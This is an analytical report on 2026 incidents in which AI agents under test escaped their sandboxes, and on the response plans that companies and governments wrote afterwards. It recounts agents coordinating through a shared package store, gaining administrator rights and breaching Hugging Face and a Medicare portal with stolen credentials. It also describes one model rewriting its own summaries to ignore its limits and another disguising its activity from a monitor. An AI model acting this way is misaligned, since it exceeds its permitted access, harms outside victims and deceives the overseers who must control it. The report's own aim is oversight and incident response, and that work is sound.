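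Hawley's main accusation was that OpenAI knew its agents were misbehaving and let the tests continue. He cited METR, but MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* points out that METR didn't establish when OpenAI found out. OpenAI's own report supports his accusation better, at least with regard to the on-call staff in June.

A senator's letter isn't legally binding, and OpenAI has given other members of Congress less than they asked for. House members requested internal incident logs by 24 August, and OpenAI sent only some of them, a week late, according to Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026). Representative Greg Casar of Texas, one of the company's critics in Congress, is a Democrat. His party will take control of both chambers, and with it the power to subpoena, on 3 January 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, *Anticipating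 the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, 2026). Hawley, a Republican, will presumably lose his chairmanship. A subpoena might also cover documents that a court would protect, because congressional committees have long claimed that attorney-client privilege doesn't bind them.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the Hugging Face attack, according to Mission Local. Separately, eight state attorneys general filed lawsuits against OpenAI on 14 October, alleging that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe while exposing children and other vulnerable users to serious risks (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*).

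The European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information in October and received their replies on 24 November. Unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* said the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies for December or January. They said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the research exemption. The maximum fine is 3 percent of a company's annual worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent the requests and was assessing the replies.

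## What response plans now say, tested against the cases

California gives a developer 15 days to report an incident, but the people on call may have only minutes to decide what to stop. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 includes a plan for responding in that time. Other companies, governments and research groups have published plans or rehearsed a crisis. The events of 2026 are a fairly good test of these plans and rehearsals.

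### What OpenAI had done and what it had promised

OpenAI lists most of its plan under "Changes made", but many of the entries describe work in progress. On 26 August, the split between completed and ongoing work was roughly as follows.

| Part of the plan | In place | Promised or in development |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Programs that read agents' reasoning and actions in frontier training, evaluations and internal coding | Coverage of every job in which a model can use tools |
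| Paging | A page at any hour for the most severe alerts; staff may end the experiment | Automatic termination if nobody answers |
| The 30-minute rule | Staff should pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false | |
| Severity triggers | | A list of behaviour that staff must escalate, with a response for each level |
| Decision rights | | Clear authority to pause work, isolate systems, notify victims and approve a restart |
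| Shutdown | Responders can end runs | A tool that halts every run of a chosen job, agent or test |

OpenAI may have since finished some of the promised items. In November, it described close monitoring as a standard part of using its models internally.

In August, OpenAI had the alarms but had not yet settled who would make which decisions. It gave three examples of what the triggers would cover: attempts to get round a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents or runs, and getting past another organisation's security. The team that noticed the message board in May had seen the first two, and a written trigger would have obliged its members to report them.

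OpenAI's plan includes a promise to settle who notifies victims. OpenAI already knew of the Medicare intrusion when it published the plan, but took another two weeks to tell Services Australia.

On 16 September, OpenAI added a framework for telling the public about misbehaving models. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, any employee can flag a case and ask the company to publish it, but technical staff make the decision. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that senior safety and alignment leaders decide whether a case needs further investigation. OpenAI admitted that it had often waited to combine several cases in one report. It can now publish a case before fixing the behaviour.

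This is an improvement, and the first six cases included some that OpenAI could easily have kept private. In one, an unreleased model had rewritten the summaries it used to continue its work so that it would disregard its normal limits. OpenAI found 27 instances of this. But a new reporting route doesn't make executives act on what they read. They didn't act when the employees emailed them about weak monitoring.

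### The 30-minute rule on 27 June

On 27 June, on-call staff let an ExploitGym run continue after responders had traced a port sweep to it. OpenAI later said the responders knew that agents were using the package store as a message board and to reach other machines.

The new rule might not have applied. OpenAI describes it as part of its monitoring of agents' reasoning, and this alert came from an ordinary security tool. The round-the-clock page is also only for the most severe alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary. A port sweep during a hacking test is unlikely to qualify. Agents using a shared service to reach other machines would be much more likely to, but the responders learned about that only by investigating, so somebody would have had to upgrade the alert partway through.

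If the rule had applied, the result would have depended on what counts as a false alert. If an alert is false only when the reported event didn't occur, the responders could not have dismissed this one, because the sweep really happened, and they should have paused the run. If an alert is also false when the event has an innocent explanation, they could have dismissed it, because ExploitGym agents are supposed to attack things. OpenAI should require staff to show that the activity was within the scope of the test before dismissing an alert.

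For that, the responders would have needed the prompt and someone who understood the test. The new rule helps because it involves the research team as well as security staff. METR's description of the July prompt suggests that the package store was out of bounds, but the June prompt may have been different.

The agents had gained administrator rights the day before, so a pause would have come too late to prevent that. But OpenAI's first confirmed sign of their scripts running inside the store is from 04:55 UTC on 29 June. OpenAI gives the date of the alert but not the hour. Even if the alert came in the last minute of 27 June in California, staff following the rule would have paused the run more than 21 hours before that first sign.

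We can only guess what would have happened next. The rule requires staff to pause "the relevant activity", which could mean one run, every ExploitGym run or every job that used the store. If they had stopped only one run, agents elsewhere could still have found the false accounts. The rule doesn't set conditions for restarting, and OpenAI's two-day halt in July showed that a pause alone achieves little. The rule would probably have delayed the takeover of the store. It would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face only if somebody had used the pause to read the agents' notes and work out why they were trying to get out.

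OpenAI's September guidelines for safety cases include a section on investigating misalignment incidents. That would be a good place to require an explanation before a restart, although the guidelines concern training and the June run was an evaluation.

An agent can also do a lot in thirty minutes. At 04:38 UTC on 11 July, a Hugging Face machine first returned its internal settings to one of OpenAI's agents. By 05:04, agents had posted working Hugging Face credentials on their message board. A team paged at 04:38 that took the full half-hour would have been four minutes too late to prevent this. The rule would still have helped greatly on 19 July, when responders took five and a half hours to begin stopping the runs.

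### Would OpenAI have known a day earlier?

OpenAI claims its current monitoring would have caught "the initial relevant activity" and paged the security team more than a day before its agents breached Hugging Face. If the breach began at 04:38 on 11 July, the page would have arrived before 04:38 on 10 July. If OpenAI counts from the first command its agents ran on Hugging Face's machines, the page could have come about eleven hours later. Either way, the 30-minute rule would have given staff ample time to stop the runs.

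OpenAI doesn't say what would have triggered the page. Its agents reached the public internet at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, more than three days before the breach, and on 9 July one of them took control of the machine its sandbox ran on. A monitor that caught the first of these steps would have given three days' warning, but OpenAI claims only one. OpenAI may have been cautious, or the monitor may have missed the earliest steps.

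The number of other pages matters just as much. Agents in a hacking test routinely look hostile, so a very sensitive monitor would have flagged hundreds of harmless agents along with the July ones. OpenAI doesn't say how many pages the monitor would have sent that week. Staff would probably have taken this one seriously if it had been one of three, but might well have dismissed it if it had been one of 300.

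The claim is somewhat plausible because the monitor reads agents' reasoning, and many of these agents wrote plainly that Hugging Face was outside their task. The monitor might do worse with an agent like Mythos 5, whose mistaken reasoning misled one of Anthropic's monitors.

OpenAI could have had an even earlier warning. On 26 May, 46 days before the break-in, agents in an unrelated research job used Hugging Face credentials that other people had left exposed to write files to the site and set up a relay there. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting this activity with the July attack, but detecting it would have shown that the company's agents would use other people's credentials on that site. OpenAI doesn't claim that its present monitor would have caught the May activity.

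The 20 September escape is a fairer test because it happened after OpenAI had expanded its monitoring. The most useful figure would be the time between the model's first question to the outside chatbot and the first pager alert to staff.

### What a pause costs

Suppose the monitors send 20 severe alerts a week and 19 are false. Staff can clear 15 of the false ones within half an hour, so they pause four harmless runs and one dangerous one. If each pause lasts 12 hours, the company loses 48 hours of harmless work a week. That matters little if the runs are small evaluations, but the loss is considerable if one of the four is a training run that occupies thousands of processors. In September, however, OpenAI stopped training and tool use by all its most capable models for 11 days, and avoiding one such pause would make up for a great many false alarms.

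Researchers help decide whether to pause their own experiments. They know the most about the work and have the most to lose if it stops. OpenAI expects the safety, security and research teams to pause together, but its rule doesn't cover what happens when they disagree. A better version would let any one team pause a run and require all of them to agree before it continued. The company would also have to protect an engineer who stopped an expensive run over a false alarm.

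Automatic termination avoids argument and works when everyone is asleep, which is useful because OpenAI's alerts in June and July all came at weekends. But it can destroy evidence, as sandbox resets did in the transcripts METR read.

Freezing an agent would usually be better than ending its run. OpenAI now requires risky model code to run inside virtual machines, which administrators can generally suspend and copy. A shutdown tool could cut the network connection, suspend the machine and save a copy before anyone deletes anything. OpenAI's description of the tools it is building doesn't mention saving a copy. However, freezing an agent doesn't stop programs it has already started on other machines.

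### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July is organised around a safety roadmap, risk reports and outside review of those reports. Anthropic's more practical response to an escape is the automatic blocking monitor it built in August.

This removes the half-hour in which an agent can continue working, and it would have suited the events of 11 July better than OpenAI's rule. But the monitor will also end some harmless tasks before anyone can object. That seems acceptable in a hacking evaluation, which staff can run again. In a long training run, blocking the action and asking a person about the rest may be more sensible.

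Google DeepMind's plan has a different purpose, which is to respond when a model becomes capable of something dangerous. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison of the companies' policies in 2025, quotes its rule that when a model reaches an alert threshold for such capabilities, bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council review and approve the response plan. A council can reasonably decide how to protect a newly dangerous model, but it would be unlikely to meet in time to stop an agent that was already posting stolen credentials.

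### Accident or adversary?

Ross Gruetzemacher, a researcher at Wichita State University, planned for much larger emergencies two months before the Hugging Face attack. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) covers cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. If regaining control is impossible, a response plan is no use, so he recommends strengthening infrastructure beforehand. For cases where it is possible but extremely costly, he separates accidental loss of control, such as many systems interacting too fast for people to intervene, from adversarial loss, in which an AI system deliberately undermines human control.

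| Class | What the incident justifies | If accidental | If adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Local measures, at most in one data centre | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, human approval at checkpoints | Closer monitoring, isolation of the system, AI countermeasures |
| 1 | Significant limits on critical infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, separation of national networks, limits on computing power | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power, a coordinated international response |
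| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure | Shutdowns in several countries at once | Shutdown of power and production, despite catastrophic side effects |

For accidents, he recommends circuit breakers, which act automatically and are easy to reset, like the trading halts that take effect when a stock market falls too fast. Against an adversary, officials should escalate deliberately and keep each measure in place until they verify that the threat is over. He thinks circuit breakers are generally unsuitable for Class 2, because a false alarm could cut off food, water and medical care for billions of people.

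The incidents of 2026 were Class 0 at most, and probably too small to meet Gruetzemacher's definition. His distinction is still useful, partly because the July agents don't fit it neatly. Their cooperation began by accident, when separate agents found the same message board. They then worked against OpenAI's controls and regained access after losing it, as an adversary would. Gruetzemacher allows for such overlaps.

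In early July, OpenAI treated the problem as an accident. Gruetzemacher warns that lifting containment before removing the threat recreates the original conditions, which is close to what happened on 8 July. He also imagines a hostile AI system that hides the means to restart itself. The signing key and forging tools that agents reused on 19 July had much the same effect, although the earlier agents don't seem to have left them for that purpose. A company that can't yet tell which kind of incident it has should stop the activity as if it were an accident, then apply the stricter standard for adversarial incidents before resuming it.

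The framework's main weakness is that it deliberately leaves out detection and verification. Staff must identify the type of incident before they can choose the right response, and OpenAI's staff misjudged the evidence several times. Gruetzemacher suggests that catastrophes may be easier to recognise than smaller incidents. He may be right, but the less disruptive responses may no longer work once an incident has become a catastrophe.

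### What governments have planned and rehearsed

Writing for RAND in July 2025, Somani and colleagues recommended that developers write clear escalation protocols, practise them regularly, and prepare fast, flexible containment measures. This advice looks good in hindsight, since OpenAI had trouble with both escalation and containment a year later. The researchers also wanted governments to consider mandatory reporting, protect employees who disclose problems, and agree with developers on what counts as loss of control and how to detect it.

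That last recommendation is the most difficult, and exercises officials have held since 2025 show why. *Responding to the Unknown* (2025), from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American policy group, describes one that the institute ran in Washington on 8 April 2025. Participants played the CIA, the State Department, the Chinese government and others. They received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI company, and later had to deal with signs of foreign interference, weak points in infrastructure and a possible Chinese breakthrough in artificial general intelligence. One participant, Peter Huang, said there was "no plan, no manual" for any of it, and doubted that anyone could write one that covered every case.

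The Institute held a second exercise in June. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, explain that the two exercises were meant to test whether policymakers understood the subject less well than AI developers, and conclude that policymakers did. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) later concluded more broadly that monitoring and response mechanisms lagged well behind what models could do. A role-playing exercise is good evidence of how well policymakers understand the subject, but weak evidence for this broader conclusion, because the participants were not testing monitoring systems.

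The Institute for Security and Technology's warning scale leaves unclear how many signs a case must show to reach a given level. The scale runs from Level 0, normal operation, to Level 5, in which control has fundamentally failed. In August 2026, the Institute placed the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute at Level 2, which covers isolated or sporadic cases. Yet the signs that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues list for Level 4 include three or more warning behaviours in a single case, and evidence of strategic concealment. By the Institute's own analysis, the Mythos 5 agent in the British tests showed unauthorised acquisition of resources, deception and manipulation. It had also edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The Level 2 rating is right if a case must show every sign of Level 4, because that list also includes widespread incidents, but it is too low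 if a few signs are enough. Officials would have to settle this before tying emergency powers to such a scale.

Senior European officials had similar trouble in table-top exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 participants playing cabinet members (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*). In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model with government backing, for large-scale cyberattacks. Without agreed thresholds, the officials spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They also had to rely on the developer's own account of the risks, and acting against the developer meant opposing a company their government had promoted.

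Those exercises were about criminal misuse, but in September Australia also depended on the developer's records and had reason to stay on good terms with it. The European officials found specific advice to the most exposed organisations more useful than broad warnings or silence. In Australia, that would have meant advising the owners of similar old portals before the prime minister's announcement.

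In September 2025, a Chinese national standards committee issued an emergency response guide for generative AI services, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), and China now classifies AI security incidents alongside natural disasters. The US cybersecurity agency CISA held two exercises with companies and foreign partners to prepare a playbook on sharing information, as its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes.

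The Cloud Security Alliance recommends that victims of security incidents replace credentials on a large scale, rebuild systems from clean copies and use AI to reconstruct events. This advice fits the Hugging Face incident very well because the Alliance drew it from that case. Replacing credentials would not have fixed the flaw in the Medicare portal, because the agent got in without credentials.

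*When should an AI incident trigger an international response* proposes eight criteria for deciding when to involve other countries, and it doesn't require proof of harm. It calls for immediate escalation in a few situations, including the theft of a model's weights and a developer's loss of control. This would have saved very little time in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI connected its agents with the attack on 20 July and announced it the next day. In the Medicare case, Australia could have been alerted four weeks earlier if OpenAI had accepted that an agent breaking into a foreign government's server counts as loss of control.
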